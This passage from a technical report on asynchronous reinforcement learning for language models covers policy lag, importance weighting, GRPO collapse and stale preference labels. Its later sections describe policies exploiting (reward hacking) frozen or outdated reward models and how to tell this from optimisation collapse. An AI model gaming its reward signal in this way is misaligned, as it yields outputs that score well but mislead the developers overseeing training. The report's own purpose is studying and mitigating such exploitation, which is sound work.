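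Both remedies make the policy drift further for the same gain. In online RLHF, it therefore reaches the limit of tolerable drift sooner and may need the next label refresh earlier in training. Noukhovitch and colleagues did not refresh the labels during their runs, so their experiments can't show this effect, which is inferred from the simulations of Gao and colleagues.

Moving GPUs from one job to the other has no such drawback, but it is only practical with many GPUs. With only four, moving one changes the balance drastically. Piché and colleagues used 48 of their 128 GPUs for generation. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used three quarters of theirs in *AREAL*, after an even split proved slower in early experiments. Their reasoning models could write up to about 32,000 tokens per response, which makes generation a large part of the work.

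### New weights in the middle of a response

In the one-step design, the generator still has to finish the longest response in each batch before it takes new weights. Newer systems remove this wait by replacing the weights while responses are still being generated.

In Piché and colleagues' system, also called PipelineRL, the generator pauses briefly after every learner update, loads the new weights and continues each response from where it stopped. Finished responses go into a queue, and new prompts take their places, so the generating GPUs always have a full load. A long response ends up as the work of several versions of the policy, with the oldest version responsible for the opening and the newest for the end. If the longest response takes $t_{\text{gen}}$ to write and an update takes $t_{\text{train}}$, the largest lag is

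$$g_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{gen}}}{t_{\text{train}}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With five minutes for the longest response and one minute per update, its first tokens are about five updates old when the learner receives them and its last tokens are nearly new. Faster training makes the lag larger, since more updates then fit into the time it takes to write one response.

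Changing weights mid-response creates two technical problems. First, the generator keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has already written, and after an update those results come from the old weights. PipelineRL keeps them because recalculating takes time, while Fu and colleagues' system, AReaL, discards and recalculates them. Second, PPO's probability ratio needs the probability of each token under the weights that produced it, and those weights can now differ between tokens in the same response. The system in *Li²SAO* (2026) solves this by saving each token's probability when it generates the token.

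Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 128 GPUs. PipelineRL reached the same rewards about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per round of generation, the most it could make without becoming unstable. They partly estimated the conventional system's speed, using a modified PipelineRL on fewer GPUs and correcting for the difference. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, adopts the same kind of update and reports up to four times the throughput on the same hardware.

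AReaL's gains are easier to check because its paper gives training hours for two synchronous systems. One is verl, a widely used library, and the other is AReaL with its asynchronous features turned off:

| Model and task | verl (hours) | AReaL, synchronous (hours) | AReaL, asynchronous (hours) | Time saved compared with verl |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 56% |
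| 7 billion, mathematics | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 51% |
| 14 billion, coding | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 51% |
| 32 billion, coding | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 33% |

The paper's headline 2.77-fold speed-up compares the first row's asynchronous run with AReaL's own synchronous version. The speed-up over verl is 2.27-fold, based on hours that Fu and colleagues estimated from verl's measured throughput. Savings above 50% exceed the limit in Lu and Luo's formula because asynchrony also shortens generation by removing the wait for the slowest response. Interrupting responses to load new weights accounts for a modest part of this reduction, raising generation throughput by 12% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

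The largest claimed speed-up comes from Meta. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports training a 405-billion-parameter policy up to 10.7 times faster than systems similar to DeepSpeed-Chat, an older library that keeps all the models on the same GPUs. That figure therefore also includes improvements unrelated to asynchrony. For example, LlamaRL can run the generator at lower numerical precision and divide it among GPUs differently from the learner. It also copies new weights directly between GPUs in about two seconds. Another library, OpenRLHF, needed 111 seconds to copy a 70-billion-parameter model, and *LlamaRL* estimates that it would need over 900 seconds at 405 billion. With copying that slow, only a long synchronisation interval would be practical.

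### Limits on lag

Without a limit, a fast generator would pile up responses from ever older versions of the policy. AReaL prevents this by controlling when the generator may start a new response. Let $N_r$ be the number of responses started so far, including the new one, $B$ the number in a training batch, $i$ the number of updates the learner has made, and $\eta$ the largest lag the developers allow. The generator may start the response only if

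$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r - 1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Take batches of 512 and a limit of $\eta = 4$. After ten updates, the learner has used ten batches, and the generator may have started at most fifteen. The extra five are the batch for the next update and four more. With $\eta = 0$, the generator may start only the batch the learner needs next, which makes the system synchronous.

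Allowing a small lag brings much of the speedup. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 1 increased training throughput from about 129,000 to 269,000 tokens per second. That is about half of the gain from the loosest setting, which reached 397,000. Fu and colleagues still recommend a fairly large limit, because with a small one a few extremely long responses can hold up the generator. They used 8 for mathematics and 4 for coding, together with a modified version of PPO that works better with old responses.

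Later systems set the limit differently. *DORA* (2026) describes a sliding window with a maximum lag of three. *Motif 3* (2026) reports allowing a lag of only one update in asynchronous runs and discarding any response older than that. Discarding a response wastes the computation used to generate it, while AReaL's rule sometimes leaves generating GPUs idle.

Part of a response's lag builds up while the finished response waits for the learner. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes this waiting time from generation time. GRPO adds a further wait, because a finished response can't go to the learner until its whole group is ready. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by sampling one response per prompt, which brings back the need for a value model. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model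 with 750 billion parameters, used this method for tasks in which the model takes many actions in a row.

### Overlap without policy lag

Asynchronous training doesn't have to use stale responses. In Lu and Luo's method, the learner starts working as soon as the first response in a batch is finished. For each response, it calculates how the weights should change and adds this to a running total. It applies the total only after processing the whole batch, then sends the new weights to the generator, so every response in the batch comes from the current policy. The order in which the responses arrive doesn't affect the update, because the changes are summed.

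Suppose four responses finish after 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and the learner needs 10 seconds to process each. A synchronous learner starts after 40 seconds and finishes after 80. An overlapping learner processes each response while the policy is writing the next, so it finishes after 50 seconds, 38% sooner.

In Lu and Luo's tests on mathematics problems, the overlap alone roughly doubled throughput. The method needs no change to PPO or GRPO and no correction for old responses. However, the generator still has to finish the longest response before the weights can change, so one very long response can leave most of the hardware idle at the end of a batch. Systems that change the weights mid-response don't have this problem. Lu and Luo's method is therefore most attractive when response lengths are fairly even or when the training algorithm is sensitive to policy lag.

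### Where human labels would enter

None of these experiments had people judging responses during training. The summarisation and chatbot runs used frozen reward models, and nearly all the others used problems with checkable answers, so scoring took almost no time. On GSM8K, checking the answers took 0.1 seconds of a 25.5-second step. AReaL checks answers on CPUs while the GPUs continue with other work.

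People could in principle take the place of this scoring stage and judge every response the policy trains on. The pipeline would then have three stages, and the slowest would set its pace:

$$T_{\text{async}} \approx \max(T_{\text{gen}},\, T_{\text{judge}},\, T_{\text{train}})$$

If each update needed 256 comparisons at two minutes each, 20 annotators working without a break would take about 26 minutes per update. The learner in the asynchronous chatbot run took 39 seconds per update, so keeping up with it would require almost 800 people working continuously. Noukhovitch and colleagues mention human labelling as one reason why rewards may arrive more slowly than the learner can use them. They compensate for slow generation by making extra updates on each batch. The same method could be used for slow labelling, but filling 26 minutes would take about 40 updates on the same 256 comparisons,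 and they tested no more than three.

This is why developers use a reward model, which lets people label responses outside the main training loop. Generation and training continue while people provide new labels, and the reward model refitted on those labels then replaces the old one in the scoring stage.

Replacing the reward model in an asynchronous pipeline needs some care, because the queue may still hold responses scored by the old one. If the old model scored one response in a GRPO group and the new model scored the rest, the learner could treat the difference between the models as a difference in quality. The simplest solution is to rescore the queued responses with the new model, which takes far less time than generating them did.

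Overlapping the stages lets a pipeline handle more batches per week, but each batch of labels still takes as long to come back. Piché and colleagues note that, with plenty of hardware, learning speed depends on how fast the system can generate a response and get feedback on it. In the earlier example, the label latency was 144 hours. In that time, the synchronous chatbot run would make 9,600 updates at 54 seconds per step, while the asynchronous run would make about 13,300 at 39 seconds per step. If the asynchronous run never pauses, its new reward model is therefore further out of date when it goes into service.

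Developers can avoid this by pausing, but then asynchrony saves little calendar time. In the earlier example, training took only 17 hours of a 161-hour cycle. Even if asynchronous training covered the tolerable distance twice as fast, in 8.5 hours, the cycle would still take 152.5 hours. The training GPUs would be free for other work 8.5 hours earlier, but the model would be finished only about 5% sooner.

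## How much policy lag can training absorb?

Training still works at a lag of more than a hundred updates in some experiments but breaks down at a lag of two in others. The learning rate explains part of the difference, because it determines how far the policy moves while the old responses are in use. Most of the rest comes from the training algorithm and how it corrects for the age of the responses. All the experiments below kept the reward model fixed or checked answers automatically, so they measure policy lag, not label staleness.

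### Counting the lag

The synchronisation interval is the number of updates between copies of the new weights to the generator. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the lag by generating $N$ mini-batches of responses at a time and making one update on each, so their interval is $N$. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the interval $s$ in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, and Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) call it $S$ in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*.

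Suppose the generator receives a copy of the learner's weights every $S = 32$ updates. The first update after a copy uses responses from the current policy, so the lag is 0. The generator's weights then stay fixed while the learner changes, so the lag grows by 1 with each update and reaches 31 before the next copy resets it to 0. In general, the lag runs from 0 to $S-1$ and averages $(S-1)/2$. In offline training the generator never gets new weights, so the lag grows for the whole run.

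This count leaves out waiting time. The one-step design from the previous section copies the weights after every update, but each batch waits one step for the learner, so its lag is 1. Huang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by stating the maximum allowed lag, $k$, directly. Training is synchronous at $k = 0$, and $k = 31$ allows the same maximum lag as an interval of 32.

### PPO slows down, online DPO holds up

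On the Reddit summarisation task, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested intervals of 1 to 64 training updates between refreshes of the generator's weights. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels for the fixed proxy reward model. Each run had 256 updates of 512 responses each, so at the longest interval the generator received new weights only once every quarter of the run.

With PPO, longer intervals gave lower gold win rates after the same number of updates. Intervals of 1 and 2 gave very similar results, and the win rate fell gradually at longer intervals. Plotted against KL distance from the starting policy, the win rates for all the intervals followed roughly the same curve. Lag made the policy improve more slowly per update, but at any given KL distance its summaries were about as good as those of a policy trained without lag.

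PPO's clipping, which limits how much one batch can change each token's probability, probably explains some of the slowdown. As the learner's weights move away from the generator's, more tokens reach this limit before the learner has trained on them, so it learns less from each batch.

PPO did best at an interval of 1 but lost much of its performance at longer ones. So did RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that has no value model. Online DPO kept far more of its performance, and at an interval of 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. One possible reason is that online DPO samples two responses per prompt. To test this, another experiment also sampled two responses but trained the policy only to imitate the better one. That method deteriorated with lag too, which suggests that DPO's advantage comes from contrasting a better response with a worse one.

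DPO also depends less on which policy generated the responses. If one summary is better than another, it is still better after the policy has changed. An old pair may be less useful because the current policy no longer generates similar responses, but the comparison remains valid without a probability ratio to correct for the change.

Lag hurt larger policies less. With online DPO, a 410-million-parameter policy ended up far from its best result at intervals of 16 and 32, while a 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best even at 64. Larger reward models did not reduce the loss from lag, although policies trained against them reached the same win rate at a smaller KL distance, as in the simulations of Gao and colleagues. At an interval of 64, the smallest reward model produced the highest win rate.

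Noukhovitch and colleagues compare their longer intervals with Llama 3's rounds of generation and labelling. The comparison applies only to the age of the responses, because Meta also refreshed its preference labels in each round.

### Fresh responses every hundred updates

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two tasks. On math problems, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. On requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT, a fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. The researchers trained the policy with DPO at several intervals, and also offline, with the starting model writing all the responses.

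The table gives the share of problems solved on Math500, a mathematics test, and the scores on two tests of instruction following, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Synchronisation interval | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| 5 | Not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
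| 100 | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| Offline | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |

On mathematics, copying the weights every hundred updates worked as well as copying them after every update. Never copying them lowered the score by five points. The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the small differences among the copying intervals mean little. These errors probably understate the uncertainty, because they come from sampling 50 answers to each problem, not from repeating the training.

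The instruction-following results are less clear. On Arena-Hard, the score at an interval of 10 is seven points below the score at 1, which is more than the stated error. But with an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the two policies scored almost the same, at 59.4 and 60.1, so the gap may come from the judge. Offline training scored far lower with both judges.

An interval of 100 worked for mathematics but not for instruction following, even though the learning rate was $10^{-6}$ for both. One difference is that the instruction-following runs had only 1,000 prompts. They used 32 per update, so at an interval of 100 the same weights would have generated responses to every prompt about three times.

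The Adam optimiser's settings differed too. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so its steps stay similar in length even when the gradients are tiny. Adding a constant called epsilon to the divisor shortens the steps when gradients are small. Lanchantin and colleagues used an epsilon of $10^{-4}$ for mathematics and $10^{-8}$ for instruction following, and found that larger values made sudden breakdowns less common. They also updated DPO's reference policy whenever they updated the generator in the mathematics runs, but kept it fixed for instruction following. The experiment can't show which of these differences made the long interval safe.

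They ran GRPO only at an interval of 1. The usual justification for training PPO on slightly old responses relies on a separate reward estimate for each token, but GRPO gives the whole response a single grade. They found no equivalent proof for GRPO and left the question to future work.

### Where GRPO breaks down

Song and colleagues took up that question with two Llama 3.2 models, of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used standard GRPO, with its usual clipping but no extra correction for lag, and varied the synchronisation interval $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$. (In the previous section, $\eta$ was AReaL's limit on lag.)

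Some runs improved for a while before the training reward suddenly collapsed. The table shows the update at which this happened. The results were the same for both models:

| Learning rate $\eta$ | $S = 8$ | $S = 16$ | $S = 32$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

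Every run with $S\eta$ up to $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ remained stable, and every run with $S\eta$ of $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. This product is roughly how far the learner's weights can move before the generator gets the new ones. Doubling the interval therefore halves the largest safe learning rate.

A second rule gives the time of collapse. In the runs that failed, the number of updates before collapse, $t$, followed

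$$t \approx \frac{3.2 \times 10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

This formula does not include the interval. The interval affects whether a run collapses, but in runs that do collapse, the learning rate alone determines when the collapse happens.

With $S = 32$ and a learning rate of $\eta = 10^{-6}$, training collapses at update 32. Lowering the rate to $10^{-7}$ delays the collapse until update 320, but the run is still unstable because $S\eta$ is $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. A developer who planned a run of 300 updates would see nothing wrong and might conclude that the lower rate had solved the problem.

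Lowering the rate by another fifth, to $8 \times 10^{-8}$, reduces the product to $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$. The 3-billion-parameter model was then still stable after about 1,400 updates, whereas the formula would put the collapse at update 400 if the lower rate only postponed it. The developer could instead keep the rate at $10^{-7}$ and copy the weights every 16 updates, which was also stable.

### Why a lower learning rate may only postpone collapse

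Song and colleagues propose a mechanism that would produce both rules. Training on old responses introduces an error into each update, and the error can grow as the learner's weights move away from the generator's. Copying the learner's weights to the generator closes this gap but does not undo the movement. If the error tends to push the learner further in the direction it is already moving, the movement can continue from one cycle to the next.

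In their model, this happens only when the push is strong enough compared with the random noise in the gradients. The strength of the push is proportional to the average lag times the learning rate, which leads to the boundary

$$\frac{S-1}{2}\,\eta = c_1$$

where $c_1$ is a constant for a given model and training set-up. Below the boundary, the drift dies out. Above it, the learner moves at a steady speed $v$ per unit of learning rate. If training fails once the weights are a distance $R$ from where they started, the failure comes at

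$$t = \frac{R}{v\eta}$$

Lowering $\eta$ always makes the journey longer. It prevents the collapse only if it also takes the run below the boundary.

With stale data, GRPO could push the policy too far in a direction that has just improved it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the generator solves a hard problem 10% of the time, while the learner has already improved to 20%. For large groups, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.3 at the old success rate and 0.4 at the new one. Dividing by 0.3 instead of 0.4 makes the update a third too large.

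On problems that the policy solves more than half the time, the same effect slows the learner down instead. The effect disappears in groups of two or three. Song and colleagues used groups of eight and did not measure whether the errors reinforced the drift overall, so this mechanism is less certain than the two rules it is meant to explain.

The rules are based on few runs. The main experiment used one random seed for each combination of model, interval and learning rate. The researchers repeated only the runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at $S = 32$, using three seeds, and at each learning rate all three had the same outcome. The collapse times are also less exact than they appear in the table, because the researchers recorded them only when the generator received new weights. At $S = 32$, a recorded time of 32 could mean a failure anywhere in the first 32 updates.

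Further runs used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different mathematics problems, at $S = 16$ only. Lowering the learning rate again delayed collapse proportionally, but collapse took twice as many updates as in the Llama runs, so the time constant has to be measured again for each set-up. The Qwen runs can't confirm the rule for the interval because they used only one interval.

Monitoring gradients gives little warning that the reward is about to drop. Song and colleagues measured how similar each gradient's direction was to that of the previous gradient. In runs just above the stability boundary, the similarity first fell to the low level seen in stable runs, then rose shortly before the reward dropped. Developers therefore need to test a setting for as long as they intend to train.

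### Weighting old responses

Instead of reducing the lag, a learner can correct for it with the probability ratios introduced earlier, called importance weights. If policy $\mu$ generated a response and policy $\pi$ is learning from it, the weight is

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

A response that is now twice as likely as when the generator wrote it counts double, and one that is half as likely counts half. For any quantity $f(y)$, such as a response's contribution to the update, this gives the correct average:

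$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[w(x,y)\,f(y)\right] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[f(y)\right]$$

The old policy must give some probability to every response the new policy might generate. Otherwise, some of those responses will never appear in the data, and importance weighting can't correct for their absence.

The correction is exact on average, but in a real batch it can be extremely noisy. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes multiply. For a 500-token response, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, if each token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.007 if each has become 1% less likely. A few responses can then outweigh the rest of the batch.

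The effective sample size measures how serious this is:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If a batch has 512 responses with equal weights, the effective sample size is 512. If one response has a weight of 100 and the other 511 have a weight of 1, it is

$$\frac{(100 + 511)^2}{100^2 + 511} \approx 36$$

The learner has processed 512 responses, but its update is about as noisy as one based on 36.

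One remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 8, the same batch has an effective sample size of about 468. The cap introduces bias, though, because it gives too little weight to a response that the current policy would write much more often than the older policy that generated it. Another remedy, masking, discards responses or tokens with extreme weights, so the learner can't learn from them.

PPO and GRPO usually weight and clip each token separately, which avoids multiplying hundreds of ratios. But this also leaves a bias, because a token's ratio corrects only for the choice of that token, not for how likely the current policy would have been to write the text before it.

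This difference helps to reconcile two explanations of collapse. Song and colleagues blame a systematic error. Their seeds collapsed at similar times, which supports this explanation, since random noise should have made the times vary more. They used clipped ratios for single tokens, which reduce noise but add bias. Huang and colleagues blame noise from uneven weights. They used weights for whole responses, which are much noisier but have little bias until they are capped. Both explanations could therefore be right for their own experiments.

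### Adjusting the learning rate to the noise

When Huang and colleagues' runs collapsed, the effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the generator's and learner's policies rose sharply and the reward dropped. Their method, variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), caps the weights at 8 and adds two further corrections.

The first correction lowers the learning rate when a batch has a small effective sample size. If $\rho$ is the effective sample size divided by the number of responses, and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is its value in a synchronous step, the learner uses

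$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}$$

The square root comes from a rule of thumb for Adam that a batch four times as large can support twice the learning rate. In the example above, $\rho$ is 36/512, or 0.07. With $\rho_{\text{on}} = 1$, the learning rate falls to about a quarter of its normal value for that update. VCPO calculates $\rho$ from the weights before capping, because the capped weights would hide the problem.

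The reference value $\rho_{\text{on}}$ matters because weights can be uneven without any lag. Generation and training software calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, and these differences add up over thousands of tokens. In the longest task Huang and colleagues tested, $\rho_{\text{on}}$ was only 0.55.

The second correction changes the baseline, the number $b$ that the learner subtracts from every reward. A response with reward $R$ and gradient $g$ contributes $w(R-b)g$ to the update. Changing $b$ does not alter this contribution on average, but it can make it much less noisy. The noise is smallest when $b$ minimises

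$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^2 (R-b)^2 \lVert g \rVert^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[w^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 R\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[w^2 \lVert g \rVert^2\right]}$$

The best baseline is an average reward in which responses with large weights and large gradients count most. Suppose a batch has two responses with equally large gradients, one correct with a weight of 3 and one wrong with a weight of 1. The ordinary average reward is 0.5, and the best baseline is 0.9. Using the best baseline instead of the ordinary average reduces the sum of the squared contributions from 2.5 to 0.9, mostly because the heavily weighted response no longer dominates.

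Calculating this baseline requires the size of each response's gradient, which would normally mean processing the batch twice. Huang and colleagues keep two running totals during a single pass and combine them at the end. This makes each training step 19% slower and uses 14% more memory, whereas a second pass would double the time.

They compared VCPO with synchronous training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), mathematics problems, and a competition test (AIME 2025) on which the model could use tools:

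| Task | Largest lag | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% |

On the tool-use task, training with capped weights alone collapsed at a lag of two. Responses could reach about 12,000 tokens, so even a small change in the policy could make the weights very uneven.

In another test, at a lag of 12, most existing corrections failed, but VCPO stayed stable. The best capping method delayed the collapse, and masking whole responses removed nearly all the training data. Adding a KL penalty to the reward, with a coefficient of 0.001, did not prevent the collapse and lowered peak accuracy. The test was harsher than a lag of 12 would be on its own, because the researchers deliberately used older GPUs that produce larger numerical differences between generation and training.

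They also report that VCPO stayed stable and matched synchronous training with lags of up to 128. Lag here means the maximum age of a response, since their queue holds responses of different ages. A pipeline is unlikely to need a lag of 128, because the speed gains had levelled off by a lag of 10.

To check whether VCPO works simply because it lowers the learning rate, Huang and colleagues trained with capped weights at a fixed rate of $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the usual value. This made training more stable, but it was slower and less accurate than with VCPO. The result suggests that lowering the rate only for unreliable batches works better than lowering it for all of them. But they tried only one lower rate, so a rate between the two might have done better. In a separate test, the new baseline also improved stability without changing the learning rate.

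### Why the safe lags differ

The next table puts the main results on the same scale. The product is the largest lag times the learning rate, in millionths:

| Training method and task | Learning rate | Largest lag | Product | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| PPO, summaries | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 63 | 189 | Little learning |
| Online DPO, summaries, 2.8B policy | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 63 | 189 | Close to its best |
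| DPO, mathematics | $10^{-6}$ | 99 | 99 | As good as no lag |
| DPO, instruction following | $10^{-6}$ | 99 | 99 | Too unstable |
| GRPO, mathematics | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 31 | 2.5 | Stable |
| GRPO, mathematics | $10^{-7}$ | 31 | 3.1 | Collapse |
| Capped weights, mathematics | $10^{-6}$ | 10 | 10 | Collapse |
| VCPO, mathematical reasoning | $10^{-6}$ | 128 | 128 | Stable |

The learning rates for the summary runs are initial rates, and they fell steadily during training. The rate for VCPO is the one before its automatic reductions, so the product overstates how far that policy moved.

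The product is useful for comparing runs of similar algorithms. With capped weights and a lag of 10, cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the product from 10 to 1 and made training more stable. This is consistent with the boundary that Song and colleagues found for GRPO, which lies above 1. The two set-ups differ in model, batch size and correction, so the agreement is only approximate.

The product is a poor guide for comparing different algorithms. On mathematics, DPO tolerated a value about thirty times the one at which GRPO collapsed. DPO doesn't rely on probability ratios, and the large epsilon in those runs probably also kept Adam's steps short. PPO slowed down on summaries but did not collapse as GRPO did. Song and colleagues' timing formula would put PPO's collapse at about update 11 of 256, so its constants clearly don't carry over to that set-up, in which responses had at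 most 128 tokens and a separate value model estimated the expected reward.

For a standard GRPO pipeline, these results favour short intervals. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Song and colleagues' boundary would allow an interval of only two or three updates, although they tested nothing shorter than eight. A longer interval requires a lower learning rate, so each update makes less progress. If the run is already at the boundary and progress per update is proportional to the learning rate, doubling the interval speeds up training only if it more than doubles the number of updates per hour.

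A developer can start with the shortest interval that keeps the GPUs reasonably busy, then find the highest learning rate at which training stays stable for the full planned run. If that rate is too low to be practical, a correction such as VCPO or a switch to online DPO may be worth the effort.

### Telling collapse from reward exploitation

In Song and colleagues' runs, the training reward collapsed because the optimisation failed. The reward came from comparing each final answer with the correct one, so there was no learned reward model to exploit and no preference labels to go out of date. Exploitation would also have raised the training reward.

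Exploitation of the reward model also occurs without lag. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, responses grew longer during training because the reward model favoured length, even when the generator received new weights after every update. The researchers therefore chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted score.

Some of their mathematics runs had the opposite problem. With a fixed reference policy, responses became extremely short and the reward on held-out problems fell. The paper calls this reward hacking too, but the score from the automatic answer check fell along with performance, so under this report's definition it was closer to an optimisation failure.

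The two failures need different remedies, because new preference labels would not have fixed the GRPO runs and copying the weights more often would not have corrected the reward model's bias toward long answers. Both problems can arise in online RLHF, so developers need to compare the reward-model score with independent judgements of the same responses. If the score and the judgements both drop suddenly, developers should first check the lag and the learning rate. If the score keeps rising while the judgements get worse, the reward model is the likely cause.

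This test could fail if an unstable update moves the policy into a region where the reward model's scores are meaningless, because the score might then stay high even though training had collapsed. None of these studies examined such a case, but the KL divergence between the generator's policy and the learner's could still reveal the collapse, since that divergence rose sharply in Huang and colleagues' collapsed runs.

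## How much label staleness is tolerable before reward exploitation returns?

There is no single limit on how stale labels can be. In two recent experiments, a policy was exploiting a frozen reward model within 200 updates. In a third, the damage was severe once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. Refitting the reward model on newer responses usually reduced exploitation but didn't end it, and in one case the policy started exploiting new faults.

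### Four rounds of refreshing

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi, reports the most complete simulation of repeated label refreshes. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for methods that learn from feedback. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers fitted a proxy reward model of 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. They then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps and used it to generate the next round's pairs. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

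In the first round, gold scores collapsed when the KL distance from the starting policy passed about 200 nats, and eventually fell below zero. When the researchers restarted the policy from the original model each round, the fourth-round reward models kept gold scores positive at those distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but the gains shrank and began to level off after the third. Some exploitation remained after four rounds in every setting they tried.

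Damage is already severe at 200 nats, so the best stopping point comes much earlier. On the curve Gao and colleagues fitted, the gold score falls back to its starting level at 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, or 7.4 times when measured in nats. If that curve applied here, and if zero were the starting policy's score, the peak would be at about 27 nats. This rough conversion suggests that a developer who waits for an obvious failure will stop far too late.

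Neither number is likely to apply to a commercial model. The first-round reward model was small and was trained on only 1,000 labels. A larger one trained on hundreds of thousands of labels should tolerate more movement.

### Newer labels or more labels?

A label refresh usually makes the labels newer and also adds to their number. To separate the two effects, Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

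| Training data in round four | Number of labels | Gold scores |
|---|---:|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | Much better than in round one |
| Equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than newest only |
| All rounds | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first row comes closest to isolating the effect of label freshness. Its reward model had as many labels as the one in round one, but they were for a trained policy's responses instead of the original model's. That was enough to prevent the collapse. This setting had only four random seeds, so the small difference between the first two rows means little. The advantage of using all rounds probably comes from having four times as much data, which is also the researchers' explanation.

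The restarts complicate the meaning of "fresh". At the start of round four, the policy is the original model again, but the newest labels describe responses from the end of round three. The policy moves toward those responses during training and then past them, so label staleness falls and then rises. The new labels therefore cover the kinds of responses the policy is about to produce. A run that continues from its latest checkpoint lacks this advance coverage because its labels always describe responses from earlier in its training.

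The KL distances reported for the later rounds are measured from the original model, not from the policy whose responses the gold model labelled, so they don't show how stale the labels are.

With 70 million parameters, averaging either the scores or the weights of the reward models from all rounds did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores came close to pooling all the labels.

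### When a refresh comes too late

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, continuing from the latest policy worked badly, even though restarting from the original model throws away a round of training. Policies that continued from an exploited checkpoint overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted each round, with reward models trained on labels sampled in the same way, kept improving.

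The researchers attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become less varied. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy still generates, so even an accurate reward model can do little if the policy has almost stopped generating good ones.

Low variety also makes the new labels less informative. Suppose a bad habit appears in a share $p$ of responses, independently of one another. A comparison shows whether judges dislike the habit only if exactly one of the two responses has it, which happens with probability

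$$2p(1-p)$$

At $p$ = 50%, half of the pairs are informative in this way. At 95%, fewer than one in ten are, and at 99%, one in fifty. A team that labels 1,000 pairs at 99% gets about 20 comparisons that bear on the habit, but it could have had 500 if it had sampled when $p$ was still 50%.

Comparing the current policy's responses with an older policy's responses avoids this problem. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used such pairs in control tasks, with a simulated judge comparing the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. When half of the pairs came entirely from the current policy, early results were worse in two of four tasks, and performance fell in later rounds in a third. In one of those tasks, a simulation of pandemic lockdowns, the mixture eventually did better, so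 pairs from the current policy alone can still be useful.

A compromise between restarting and continuing is to start each round from a weighted average of the previous round's first and last weights. Wolf and colleagues found that this method improved steadily over the rounds, particularly with the larger reward model, but didn't recover the runs with the worst exploitation. The safest course is to keep a checkpoint from before exploitation began and resume from it after the refresh.

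### Updating the reward model at every step

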